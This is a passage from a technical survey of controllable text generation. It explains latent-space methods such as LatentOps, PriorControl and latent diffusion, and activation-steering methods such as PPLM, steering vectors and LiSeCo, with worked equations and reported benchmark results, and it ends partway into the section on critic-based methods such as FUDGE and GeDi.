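where q(z | s) is the cloud and N(0, I) is the standard Gaussian. Because of the random draw, the decoder must learn to write nearly the same sentence from neighbouring points. The KL term pulls all the clouds towards one simple distribution, the prior, so that a random draw from the prior has a fair chance of landing somewhere useful. The two terms compete. A coordinate with mean 1 and width 0.5 costs 0.82 nats, while one with mean 0 and width 1 costs nothing but tells the decoder nothing about the sentence.

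### LatentOps: following a classifier through the space

In *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022) built a variational autoencoder around GPT-2 Large and called the method LatentOps. Each latent vector has only 64 numbers. To feed these vectors into GPT-2, they added small feed-forward layers and one new transformer layer between the embedding layer and the original first layer. They trained only these additions and the embedding layer, keeping GPT-2's other weights frozen.

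LatentOps changes the embedding layer of the base model, which in GPT-2 Large holds about 64 million of roughly 770 million weights, or about 8 per cent. PriorControl changes none of the base model's weights. To recover the original GPT-2 after using LatentOps, a user has to restore the old embedding layer as well as remove the additions.

After this, the autoencoder stays fixed and each attribute needs only a small classifier that reads it from z. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 200 labelled sentences per class. They express the classifier's output as an energy, which is the negative log probability of the wanted attribute:

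E(a | z) = − log p(a | z)

If the classifier scores a vector 2 for positive and 0 for negative, the softmax gives a probability of 0.88 and the energy is 0.13. For a vector with the scores reversed, the energy is 2.13. The target distribution is Bayes' rule again, with vectors in place of texts:

p(z | a) ∝ p(z) · exp(−E(a | z))

To draw from it, LatentOps borrows an ordinary differential equation from image generation. The equation describes how a point moves as a process of gradual noising runs backwards, from pure noise at time T to a finished vector at time 0:

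dz = − ½ β(t) [z + ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(a | z)] dt

Here β(t) sets the speed and ∇ is the gradient with respect to z. For a standard Gaussian, ∇ log p(z) is −z, so the first two terms cancel and leave

dz = ½ β(t) ∇E(a | z) dt

Since time runs backwards, dt is negative and the point moves towards lower energy. A standard solver computes this path, and GPT-2 turns the final vector into a sentence.

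The cancellation is sound, but the derivation also assumes that the classifier's probability is the same at every noise level. In a real noising process, a vector at time T contains almost no information about the original attribute, so the classifier's pull should start near zero and reach full strength only at the end of sampling. Suppose, in one dimension, that the log probability of the attribute rises by c for each unit of z. Exact conditioning moves the centre of the Gaussian from 0 to c, whereas full pull throughout moves every point by c times half the integral of β. PriorControl later used the same kind of equation with β running between 20 and 0.1 over one unit of time, which gives a shift of about 5c. LatentOps is therefore better understood as an optimiser that pushes vectors deep into the region where the classifier is confident than as an exact sampler.

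The simple prior was also less useful in practice than in theory, because vectors drawn from the standard Gaussian did not always decode to coherent text. The encoded sentences did not quite fill that distribution, so Liu and colleagues trained another small network to produce vectors like those of real sentences and started from its output.

On Yelp reviews, a separate classifier found the wanted sentiment in 99 per cent of LatentOps sentences, compared with 86 per cent for the gradient method of Dathathri and colleagues and 77 per cent for Yang and Klein's critic, both with the same small number of labels. LatentOps took 5.5 seconds to generate 150 sentences, while the critic took 36.1 and the gradient method 3,182. Its sentences also repeated one another less. But their perplexity was 30.4, compared with 10.3 for the critic and 15.9 for real reviews. Some of that gap comes from the model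 used to measure perplexity, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same reviews as the rivals' base model.

LatentOps can also edit an existing sentence by starting from its encoded vector. In one example, it changed a sentence saying that the flowers and prices "were great" to say that they "were terrible". The method made up to 20 slightly different versions of each edit and kept the one that best combined the new attribute with the old content. Choosing from 20 versions instead of two raised sentiment accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent. All these experiments used single sentences, and Liu and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to longer texts.

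### PriorControl: one Gaussian for each attribute

PriorControl models where positive sentences lie in the latent space, while a classifier only learns what separates them from negative ones. A classifier can assign a very high probability to a point far from any sentence, because none of its training data came from there.

The region of positive sentences may be curved like a banana, in which case the midpoint between two of them can lie outside it. PriorControl straightens such shapes by mapping them to the prior space with a normalizing flow, F, a neural network built only from steps that can be undone exactly. F turns each latent vector x into a point z = F(x) that also has 768 numbers. In the prior space, each attribute a has its own Gaussian, with centre μₐ and a width σₐ in each dimension.

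Stretching space changes densities. If F doubles every length on a line, points that filled half a unit now fill a whole one, so the density before the map was twice the density after it. In many dimensions, the corresponding factor is the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of F's derivatives:

p(x | a) = π(F(x) | a) · |det dF/dx|

where π is the Gaussian density. Training maximises the probability of the labelled vectors, which gives the loss

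L = − Σ [log π(F(x) | a) + log |det dF/dx|]

The first term alone would reward a map that squeezes all the positive sentences onto the centre of their Gaussian. But such a map shrinks volumes towards zero, so the log-determinant in the second term falls without limit. This penalty keeps the points spread out, so the flow has to fit the shape of the Gaussian.

PriorControl's flow has eight layers and took about nine hours to train on one graphics processor, with the encoder, the prefix network and GPT-2 frozen. A single flow covers eight attributes: two sentiments, four topics, toxic and non-toxic. Each training sentence needs a label for only one aspect, so a film review can have a sentiment label and no topic label.

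To write a positive text, the method draws a point

z = μₐ + σₐ · ε, with ε drawn from N(0, λ²I)

and then maps it back to x, expands x into a prefix and lets GPT-2 write. The sampling width λ is the user's choice. At 1, the draws follow the trained Gaussian, and smaller values keep them closer to the centre. The main experiments used 0.6.

### What the sampling width does

*Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* explains the effect of λ with two Gaussians on a line. The wanted attribute has the distribution N(0, 1) and the unwanted one N(1.5, 1). The two densities are equal at the midpoint, 0.75, and the wanted one is higher everywhere to the left. A draw from N(0, λ²) falls on that side with probability

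P = Φ(0.75 / λ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This gives 0.773 at λ = 1 and 0.933 at λ = 0.5, so a narrower draw strays less often into territory where the other attribute is more likely. The table sets these values beside measurements on generated text. Distinctness is the average of Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3, in per cent.

| λ | P in the example | Positive texts (%) | Negative texts (%) | Perplexity | Distinctness |
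|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.773 | 78.7 | 99.1 | 85.0 | 64.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.826 | 88.5 | 99.4 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.894 | 94.3 | 99.9 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.933 | 97.4 | 99.9 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.994 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 40.3 | 58.2 |
| 0.0 | 1.000 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 34.3 | 49.9 |

As λ falls, relevance rises, perplexity drops and the texts become more alike. At λ = 0 every positive text starts from the same vector, so the method uses a single prefix per attribute, like prefix tuning, and the remaining variety comes from sampling the tokens. That setting gives the best relevance and perplexity in the table, so the Gaussian mainly adds diversity and makes the other two measures worse.

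The figures for positive texts match the example closely, but only by coincidence. The example's gap of 1.5 is only illustrative, and the trained Gaussians are much further apart. Their widths are about 0.8, and the centres for positive and negative differ by 0.199 per dimension on average. Over 768 dimensions, the centres are at least 0.199 · √768 = 5.5 apart, or 6.9 widths. Even at λ = 1, more than 99.9 per cent of the draws for "positive" have a higher density under the positive Gaussian than under the negative one. Overlap therefore can't explain why a fifth of the texts meant to be positive were not. It also can't explain why negative texts did so much better, since the example treats the two attributes alike.

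Discrete, the earlier method from which PriorControl took its encoder and prefix network, offers a better clue. It skips the Gaussians and uses the vectors of training sentences. With an average random seed, the vectors of positive reviews produced positive texts 77.8 per cent of the time, almost the same as PriorControl at λ = 1, so the shortfall was already present in the step from vector to text. GPT-2 also had to continue openings such as "The potato" and "The issue focused on", which may suit complaints better than praise. The flow did add a separate problem, raising perplexity from 46.4 with the real vectors to 85.0 with the sampled ones.

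### Moving between two attributes

A weight α mixes two opposite attributes:

z = α · z_neg + (1 − α) · z_pos

If both Gaussians have width σ and α is the weight on "negative" or "toxic", the mixture has width σ · √(α² + (1 − α)²). At α = 0.5, the spread of the draws is therefore about 30 per cent smaller than at either end. The next table shows the measured results at λ = 1. Its second column shows how often the positive density should be higher, calculated for centres 6.9 widths apart.

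| α | Higher positive density (%) | Positive texts (%) | Non-toxic texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | under 0.1 | 0.8 | 20.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 22.3 | 55.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 33.6 | 68.3 |
| 0.4 | 83 | 50.3 | 76.4 |
| 0.3 | 96 | 61.9 | 78.0 |
| 0.2 | 99.4 | 73.5 | 86.9 |
| 0.0 | over 99.9 | 86.3 | 92.6 |

Both measured columns rise at every step, so α gives graded control, but its scale has to be found by experiment. Texts are evenly split between positive and negative at α = 0.4, and between toxic and non-toxic at about 0.7. The text also changes far more gradually than the densities. At α = 0.3, nearly all the draws lie on the positive side, yet more than a third of the texts are negative.

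Small differences in these tables may be due to chance. The settings at α = 0 are the same as for positive texts at λ = 1 in the previous table, but the results are 86.3 and 78.7 per cent. The main experiments used 175 texts per attribute, with five continuations for each of 35 openings. If these runs did too, each figure has a standard error of about three points.

The weight can also go slightly beyond the end of the scale, which moves the draws away from the opposite attribute. In the example on a line, shifting the centre by 0.2 raises the probability from 0.773 to 0.829, about as much as reducing λ to 0.8. In the experiments at λ = 0.6, a shift of 0.2 raised average relevance for sentiment from 97.1 to 99.7 per cent, and perplexity hardly changed. At least for small shifts, this improves relevance with less of a drawback than narrowing the draws.

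A further experiment compared classifiers with densities as guides. It started from draws at λ = 1, which had an average relevance of 88.9 per cent for sentiment, and moved them with an equation like that of LatentOps. Relevance fell to 87.9 per cent with a classifier's energy and rose to 99.8 per cent with the log density of the attribute's Gaussian. The second result is weaker evidence for modelling densities than it looks, because the gradient of a Gaussian's log density always points to its centre, so the equation does much the same as reducing λ. The density-guided samples had a perplexity of 34.8 and a distinctness of 52.1, compared with 34.8 and 52.3 for plain sampling at λ = 0.1.

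### Testing the three stated properties

PriorControl comes with three mathematical properties that are meant to ensure that control in the prior space carries over to the latent space.

Under the "attribute preservation" property, a point z has attribute a if π(z | a) is greater than zero, and p(x | a) is then greater than zero too. This implication is true, but a Gaussian density is greater than zero everywhere, so by this definition every point has every attribute. Even the centre of the negative Gaussian counts as positive. More usefully, drawing z from the Gaussian for a and mapping it back gives exact samples from the flow's model of p(x | a). How well that model matches real positive sentences depends on training.

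"Inequality maintenance" has more content. It says that if a point is more probable under one attribute than under another in the prior space, the same holds in the latent space. Both densities get the same Jacobian factor, so it cancels in their ratio:

p(x | a₁) / p(x | a₂) = π(z | a₁) / π(z | a₂)

If the densities at z are 0.4 and 0.1 and the factor is 5, the densities at x are 2.0 and 0.5, and the ratio is 4 in both spaces. The difference grows from 0.3 to 1.5 but keeps its sign. If both attributes are equally common, a ratio of 4 means that the flow gives the point an 80 per cent chance of having the first attribute.

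The remaining property, "intersection invertibility", is the special case in which the ratio is 1, so points where two attributes are equally probable in one space map to points where they are equally probable in the other. This too is exact, but both probabilities can be tiny, so the property's use for combining attributes depends on how close such points lie to both centres. The best meeting point in the prior space also may not be the best one in the latent space, because the Jacobian varies from place to place.

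None of the three properties concerns the text. They hold for any smooth invertible map, even an untrained flow with random weights, provided that the Gaussians define the latent densities. Whether a decoded review is positive depends on the encoder, the prefix network, GPT-2 and the opening words, and the evidence for this is entirely experimental. The row for α = 0.3 shows how far the sentiment of the text can diverge from what the latent properties suggest.

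### How much data the methods need

PriorControl worked well with 2,500 training sentences for each topic and 5,000 for each sentiment, but it does not suit cases with only a few examples. The amounts also have to be balanced, because all the attributes share one flow and the Jacobian term favours any attribute with far more data unless the others get extra training steps. The published version trained all eight attributes together, so adding a ninth would presumably require retraining the flow.

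LatentOps needs just 200 labels per class and a new classifier for each new attribute. But its autoencoder was first trained on 443,000 unlabelled Yelp sentences, and its output stays close to that kind of text. The classifier better suits a user with plenty of unlabelled text and few labels, while the flow better suits one with several thousand labels per attribute. The least demanding option is to add a fixed vector to the encoded sentence. The survey *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) points out that such arithmetic assumes that attributes are roughly linear and separate from one another in the space.

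### From flows to diffusion

Some later work stayed close to PriorControl. *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2025) describes MAGIC, a 2024 method that creates artificial points in the latent space to balance attributes that tend to occur together. Much of the recent research replaces the Gaussian prior with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from the vectors of real sentences. To generate a new vector, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. *Cosmos* (2025) reports that early systems of this kind used diffusion only to supply a vector to an ordinary language model, which wrote the text.

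For control, a classifier adds its gradient at each step:

∇ log p(z | a) = ∇ log p(z) + g · ∇ log p(a | z)

The number g sets the strength of the control. The first term, which is learned, pulls the vector towards plausible sentences, while the classifier pulls it towards the attribute. *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the vectors of Sentence-T5, a ready-made sentence encoder. Given the opening words, the diffusion model proposes a vector for the continuation, and a small network turns that vector into a soft prompt of eight positions. Controlling a new attribute requires training only a logistic regression, a simple classifier.

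They also measured how closely the text follows its vector, by encoding the finished text and comparing the result with the proposal. On a scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and a perfect match scores 100, the similarity was 59.1 with a clean proposal and 36.7 when noise completely replaced the proposal. The vector clearly influenced the text but left the decoder a lot of freedom. Most of the extra time comes at the start, since the model plans once and then writes normally. A text of 32 tokens took 7.4 times as long as with plain GPT-2, and one of 256 tokens took 1.7 times as long.

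In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained the diffusion and language models together. Their classifier learns from vectors with different amounts of noise and receives the noise level as an input, which avoids LatentOps's assumption of a constant pull. In tests with 1,000 neutral openings, the system balanced control and perplexity better than DExperts (which steers with small fine-tuned language models) for both negative sentiment and toxicity reduction.

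Strictly speaking, neither system uses a frozen base model. The 2024 system fine-tuned its decoder, and the 2026 one, built on GPT-2 Large, has 956 million trainable parameters and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Users can add attributes later without further training of the language model, but only after someone has trained a special model that the vectors can steer. We can't tell from either set of experiments how well the approach would work with a much larger decoder.

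Research in 2026 has concentrated on the latent space itself. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) calls building a suitable space the major challenge, and trains the encoder, diffusion model and decoder jointly. *TextLDM* (2026) identifies the quality of the representation as the bottleneck, and aligns its encoder with a frozen language model. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) turns a pretrained model into both encoder and decoder with lightweight adaptation. With Google's Gemma, a few coordinates of the resulting vectors were orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A simple Gaussian fits such vectors poorly, so the method adds a small network to reshape them. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) steers a frozen diffusion language model with a small probe, but acknowledges that continuous diffusion models still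 do worse than models that write token by token.

A prior can also be learned over a language model's own activations, without a separate space of sentences. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on these activations and uses it to keep edited activations similar to those the language model produces naturally.

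## How can a model's own activations be moved into a chosen region?

A sentence latent space has to be built before it can be used for control, but the base model already computes a vector for every token in every layer. These activations also carry information about tone and topic, and several methods edit them while the model generates text. The methods differ mainly in whether each edit comes from a gradient calculated at every token, a fixed vector calculated in advance, or a formula that depends on the current activation.

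### PPLM: gradient steps at every token

The plug and play language model (PPLM) of Dathathri and colleagues edits the keys and values, H, stored for the text so far. To control a topic, it needs only a list of words, and the attribute score, log p(a | x), is the logarithm of the total probability the model gives those words as the next token. For sentiment, the score comes from a one-layer classifier applied to the average of the model's final activations.

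For each new token, the model calculates its next-token probabilities and the attribute model scores them. Backpropagation then works out how small changes to the stored keys and values would raise the score, and PPLM adds them to a running edit ΔH:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here α is the step size, and γ sets how much the step depends on the length of the gradient. After three to ten steps, the model runs again with H + ΔH and samples a token. The sentiment classifier has to score a token before the model samples it, so PPLM feeds the classifier an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities.

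Without a check, these steps soon produce unnatural text that only fools the attribute model. PPLM therefore includes a small penalty on the KL divergence between the edited and the original next-token distributions. It also samples from a compromise between the edited distribution p̃ and the original p:

p_final ∝ p̃ˢ · p¹⁻ˢ, with s between 0.8 and 0.95

If the edit lowers the probability of "dull" from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises that of "thrilling" from 0.4 to 0.8, setting s to 0.9 gives probabilities of 0.23 and 0.77.

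Human annotators found the wanted topic in 11.1 per cent of texts generated without control and 46.9 per cent of those generated with gradient steps alone. For the wanted sentiment, the figures were 19.3 and 39.6 per cent. Generating several controlled drafts and keeping the best raised the figures to 51.7 per cent for topic and 73.7 per cent for sentiment. The edits also made related words that were not on the list more likely. On prompts designed to provoke racist output, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent. On ordinary openings that named one of three ethnic or religious groups, the share fell for two groups and rose from 8 to 10 per cent for the third.

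The main drawback is that the method is slow. With ten steps, each token takes at least eleven forward passes and ten backward passes, compared with one forward pass in normal generation. This is why the method was so much slower than LatentOps and the critic on Yelp reviews.

### Fixed steering vectors

A steering vector avoids this cost because its users calculate the edit once, before generation. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describe the common version, contrastive activation addition. Each training example has a question x, an answer y⁺ that shows the wanted behaviour and an answer y⁻ that does not. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as y⁺ and "No" as y⁻. The model reads the question with each answer in turn, and the steering vector is the average difference between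 the activations a at the answer token in one layer:

s = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Subtraction removes much of what the two versions share, such as the subject of the question. During generation, the user adds λs to the activations in that layer, where λ sets the strength. This takes almost no extra time, but the edit is the same for every input, so a sentence that is already cheerful gets the same push as a gloomy one.

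### LiSeCo: the smallest edit that reaches the range

Linear Semantic Control, or LiSeCo, adjusts the edit to the activation. Cheng and Amo Alonso train a linear probe for each layer, which gives an activation x the score

f(x) = ν(w · x)

Here w is a vector of trained weights and ν a strictly increasing function, such as the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. The user chooses a range of allowed scores from α_min to α_max. In each controlled layer, LiSeCo then finds the shortest edit θ that brings the score into the range:

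minimise ‖θ‖² subject to α_min ≤ ν(w · (x + θ)) ≤ α_max

The solution has a closed form. If the score is already in the range, θ is zero. If it is too high,

θ = [(ν⁻¹(α_max) − w · x) / ‖w‖²] · w

If it is too low, α_min replaces α_max. For the sigmoid, ν⁻¹(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), so an upper bound of 0.01 means w · x may not exceed −4.6. The proof in the paper's appendix has ν where it should have ν⁻¹, but the theorem in the main text is correct.

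A probe with w = (3, 4), no sigmoid and an upper bound of 5 gives the activation (2, 1) a score of 3 · 2 + 4 · 1 = 10, which is 5 too high. Since ‖w‖² is 25, the edit is (−5/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), and the new activation, (1.4, 0.2), scores exactly 5. This edit has a length of 1, compared with 1.67 for lowering only the first coordinate and 1.25 for lowering only the second. The shortest edit lies along w because movement perpendicular to w adds length without changing the score.

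The next table compares this rule with adding (−0.6, −0.8) to every activation, as a fixed steering vector would.

| Activation | Original score | Score after the fixed edit | Score after LiSeCo's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | −2 | 3 |

The fixed edit is too weak for the second activation and unnecessary for the third, but it is the best choice when the goal is the lowest score achievable with an edit of limited length. Cheng and Amo Alonso also consider this problem, and the solution for every activation is a step of the maximum length directly against w. This makes their distinction between steering and control more concrete. Steering with a fixed vector sets the size of the edit but not the resulting score, whereas LiSeCo controls at least the activations, because it keeps their score within a set range and lets the size of the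 edit vary.

LiSeCo makes the smallest possible edit within each layer, but the combined edits may not be the smallest possible across the whole model, because an edit in layer 8 changes what layer 9 receives. Finding the smallest combination would require backpropagation at every token, so LiSeCo solves each layer separately. This still guarantees that the scores are in range in every controlled layer.

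### What happened to the text

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the method on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained the toxicity and sentiment probes on 24,000 texts each and the language probes on about 1,600 English and Spanish sentences. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90 per cent accurate for toxicity, just over 80 per cent for sentiment and nearly 100 per cent for language. Training took about two minutes per layer. In a test on Llama, 250 examples were enough to train a decent toxicity probe.

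The models then continued ten-word openings with up to 100 tokens. For toxicity and sentiment, the uncontrolled model had continued half of the openings in a toxic or negative way. There were 500 openings per model for sentiment, 160 to 186 for toxicity and 200 for language. The comparison methods were a written instruction to an instruction-tuned version of each model, a fixed vector derived from two contrasting words (ActAdd), and AcT, which learns a map from the activations of unwanted texts to those of wanted ones.

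After the edits, the probe scores fell within the chosen range for every task and model, as the theorem requires. Lower ranges consistently produced fewer toxic or negative texts, but even the most extreme settings did not eliminate them. For negative sentiment, LiSeCo was about as effective as AcT and better than the other two methods, while producing more natural text, as measured by perplexity. It was also competitive at reducing toxicity. When the original continuation was harmless, LiSeCo left the text's toxicity, sentiment and perplexity mostly unchanged, while the other methods often made the text less natural. The comparison between methods is more informative than the improvement over the uncontrolled model, because some openings were chosen after a single toxic continuation and would have led to a harmless one on a second try, even without control.

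The clearest results come from switching English text to Spanish. The table gives the average probability that a separate language classifier assigned to Spanish. The probes were trained only on sentences from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks.

| Opening text | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training text | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
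| Parliamentary speeches | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Given code, the models often wrote their comments in Spanish. Gemma's errors included French and Portuguese, and it often needed several tokens to switch.

The choice of layers had a large effect. Editing one middle layer gave average probabilities of 0.78 for Llama, 0.46 for Gemma and 0.57 for Mistral, while editing every layer from the eighth upwards gave 0.99, 0.92 and 0.99. Including the earliest layers brought little or no further benefit and raised perplexity from 11.0 to 21.5 on Llama and from 11.8 to 41.8 on Mistral.

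### From the activation to the text

The theorem guarantees the probe's score and nothing more. An appendix to the LiSeCo paper gives a condition under which the guarantee would extend to the output. Let a be the function that scores the attribute of the output, and let R(x) be what the remaining layers produce from the activation x. The condition is

f(x) = a(R(x)) for every possible activation x

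If this condition holds, keeping f(x) in the range provably keeps the attribute there too. But the condition is extremely demanding, because a linear probe would have to reproduce the combined effect of all the later layers and the scorer, even for activations that never occur in practice. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that such assumptions rarely hold. The condition also treats the output as a function of one activation, although the later layers attend to other tokens too and the attribute belongs to a text of many sampled tokens. In practice, the argument depends on four weaker premises.

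Cheng and Amo Alonso used the accuracy of their probes to test whether the attribute is linearly represented, and found that this holds approximately. But a probe can be accurate because it detects something that merely accompanies the attribute. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that information can be readable from activations without affecting the output. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found directions that distinguish empathetic from unempathetic text, but adding or removing them changed automated empathy scores only partly at best. It contrasts this with earlier work in which the same kind of edit to a sentiment direction did affect the output, so positive reviews may be one of the easier cases. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) similarly found that a probe could detect medical language models' errors but a fixed vector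 did not correct them.

**The method assumes that the probe reads the attribute correctly outside its training data.** The Spanish results test this on new kinds of text, and Gemma often fails. The assumption must also hold for edited activations, which may be unlike any that the model produces naturally. LiSeCo takes this for granted, but later evidence suggests that the probe's probabilities cannot be taken literally there. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) used the method to make models finish a story in a different language from its opening. Limiting the source language's probability to 0.1 worked less well than much stricter bounds, and for most models the best bound was 0.00000001. With a sigmoid, that bound is about eight times as far past the probe's dividing line as 0.1 is. If the probabilities were accurate, the 0.1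 bound would already have produced the target language nine times out of ten.

Michaelov and colleagues compared LiSeCo with a fixed vector on eight models and twelve pairs of languages. An ending counted as successful only if it was in the right language, closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one, and reasonably well formed. LiSeCo did better on five models, even though it used one setting for all of them and the fixed vector was tuned to each. There was no clear difference on Qwen 3, and the fixed vector did better on EuroLLM and Gemma 3. On EuroLLM, LiSeCo worked only when switching to English or from English to Spanish. One possible reason is that a probe trained on two languages divides the whole space between them, so the "Hindi" side may also contain activations for other languages. An edit could then move an activation to that side without making the model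 write Hindi.

Later layers could undo the edit. LiSeCo makes this less likely by correcting the score again in each controlled layer, and its weak results with a single controlled layer suggest that the repetition helps. But each correction changes the activation only along the probe's direction, so later layers could still recover the attribute from other directions. No experiment in the LiSeCo paper isolates this effect.

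A model can also recover from steering through the text it has already written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering their activations towards an unrelated subject. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by describing body positions, then said it had made a mistake and started again with a better answer, while the steering was still active. Successful restarts like this occurred in 3.8 per cent of its responses, in fewer than 1 per cent for four smaller models, and in none of 7,892 responses without steering. An instruction to watch for digressions raised the rate to 14.8 per cent.

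These restarts seem to be mostly a reaction to the text already written, because an unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself even more often. Steering towards a positive tone would not create such an obvious mistake, so the rates may not apply to ordinary attribute control. The rates also exclude any cases where the model recovered without explicitly restarting.

The evaluator's agreement with the probe was largely built into the toxicity and sentiment tests, since the same classifier labelled the probes' training texts and judged the final outputs. The probe would learn any systematic mistake the classifier made, and outputs reflecting that mistake would then score well. The language test is more independent because the training sentences had known languages and a separate classifier judged the outputs. None of these three tests checked whether people would agree with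 the classifiers. The PPLM tests give a reason for caution, since an external classifier found the wanted sentiment far more often than human annotators did.

LiSeCo therefore controls activations and steers text, as do other methods that adjust their strength according to a probe. *RAPTOR* (2026) moved probe scores to extreme targets with near-perfect success, but evaluated the generated text separately because the scores alone do not guarantee its quality.

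### When a steering vector pushes the wrong way

Fixed vectors do not guarantee even a particular probe score, and their average effect can hide large differences between inputs. Braun and colleagues trained vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how far the vector moved the model's preference towards the answer that showed the behaviour. The average effect was positive, but on about a third of all questions the preference moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3 per cent for the most reliable behaviour to 50 per cent for the least reliable.

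The quality of the average explains much of this variation. Suppose two training examples have activation differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, (3, 0), points in nearly the same direction as both. If the differences are (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the average is (0.5, 1), which is at right angles to the second difference. In the experiments, vectors worked better when the individual differences pointed the same way and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Developers can check both conditions before generating any text.

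More training examples do not solve the problem. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated samples gave almost identical vectors, so the average was already well estimated. Changing the training prompts sometimes produced vectors that pointed in very different directions but performed similarly. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that one direction is too simple to represent many behaviours. The evidence fits this explanation, but it comes from correlations on one fairly old model and does not include free text.

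Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors meant to replace worked examples in a prompt, such as pairs of words and their opposites, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. Many models did not improve and some got worse, even after a search for the best layer. A vector method that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

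*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to choose the concept and layer in advance. The method uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an earlier activation to see which token the model would predict at that point. Across 24 concepts and five models, the lens's best accuracy for a concept strongly predicted how well a vector could steer it, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. It was easy to steer which continent a place is in, but almost impossible to steer whether a number is odd or even.

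Billa's results also show that information can be present in a layer even when a simple vector cannot steer the model there. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small non-linear network recovered the right answer more than 70 per cent of the time for all five main types of task, while the logit lens never did. Steering had no effect in that layer, although it worked in later ones. Steering in the middle of the model, as is usually advised, can therefore fail even when a probe finds the concept there.

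This test covers only single-token answers, and a poor result does not always rule out steering. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared the logit lens with vectors for whole tasks in 72 combinations of task and model. Contrary to expectation, there were only three cases where the lens could decode the answer but the vector failed to produce it. Vectors added in early layers commonly led to the right answer even though the lens could not decode it in any intermediate layer. Such a vector apparently encodes an instruction for the later layers rather than a particular word. A poor logit-lens score is therefore weak evidence against steering for an attribute such as a positive tone, which many different words can express. Generating text with and without the vector and counting how often it helps is a surer test.

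## How does a critic steer generation one token at a time?

A critic acts on the next-token probabilities, after the model's last layer. An edit to an activation still has to pass through the remaining layers, so its effect on the text is harder to predict. Following Bayes' rule, the controller multiplies each candidate token's probability by the critic's estimate that the finished text will have the desired attribute if that token comes next, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. In the review that begins "The film was", this raised the probability of "thrilling" from 0.4 to 0.84.

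V(text) is the probability that a text will have the attribute if the base model finishes it without control. One way to estimate V is to have the model finish the text many times and calculate the fraction of results that have the attribute. With 256 continuations, the standard error is at most about 0.03, but comparing ten candidate tokens this way takes 2,560 continuations for every token written. A critic replaces this sampling with a learned estimate of V.

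### Three ways to estimate the chance of success

FUDGE, the method of Yang and Klein, trains a classifier on unfinished texts. A positive review of 100 tokens supplies 100 training examples, one ending at each token, all labelled "positive". Both positive and negative reviews can start with "The", so the classifier learns to score that opening near 0.5. Longer openings reveal more about how the review will end, so their scores move towards 0 or 1. The classifier therefore learns to predict whether the finished review will be positive, rather than judging only the words written so far.

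Looking ahead in this way helps with verse. Yang and Klein asked GPT-2 Medium for the second line of a couplet, which had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. They trained one critic for each requirement and added the logarithms of the three estimates. The base model never met all three requirements, while a fine-tuned version did so 21 per cent of the time and the model with critics 44 per cent. In one line that had to rhyme with "fear", the model could have written "clear" after seven syllables. It wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" in the tenth syllable, where the rhyme belonged.

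FUDGE's classifier has to be run on each candidate token separately, so Yang and Klein only scored the 200 tokens with the highest probability under the base model. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) scores the whole vocabulary at once. It uses a small language model fine-tuned on texts that each began with a label, such as "positive" or "negative". As with contrastive prefixes, Bayes' rule turns this model into a classifier. The score for "positive" is the text's probability under that label, divided by the sum of the text's probabilities under both labels.

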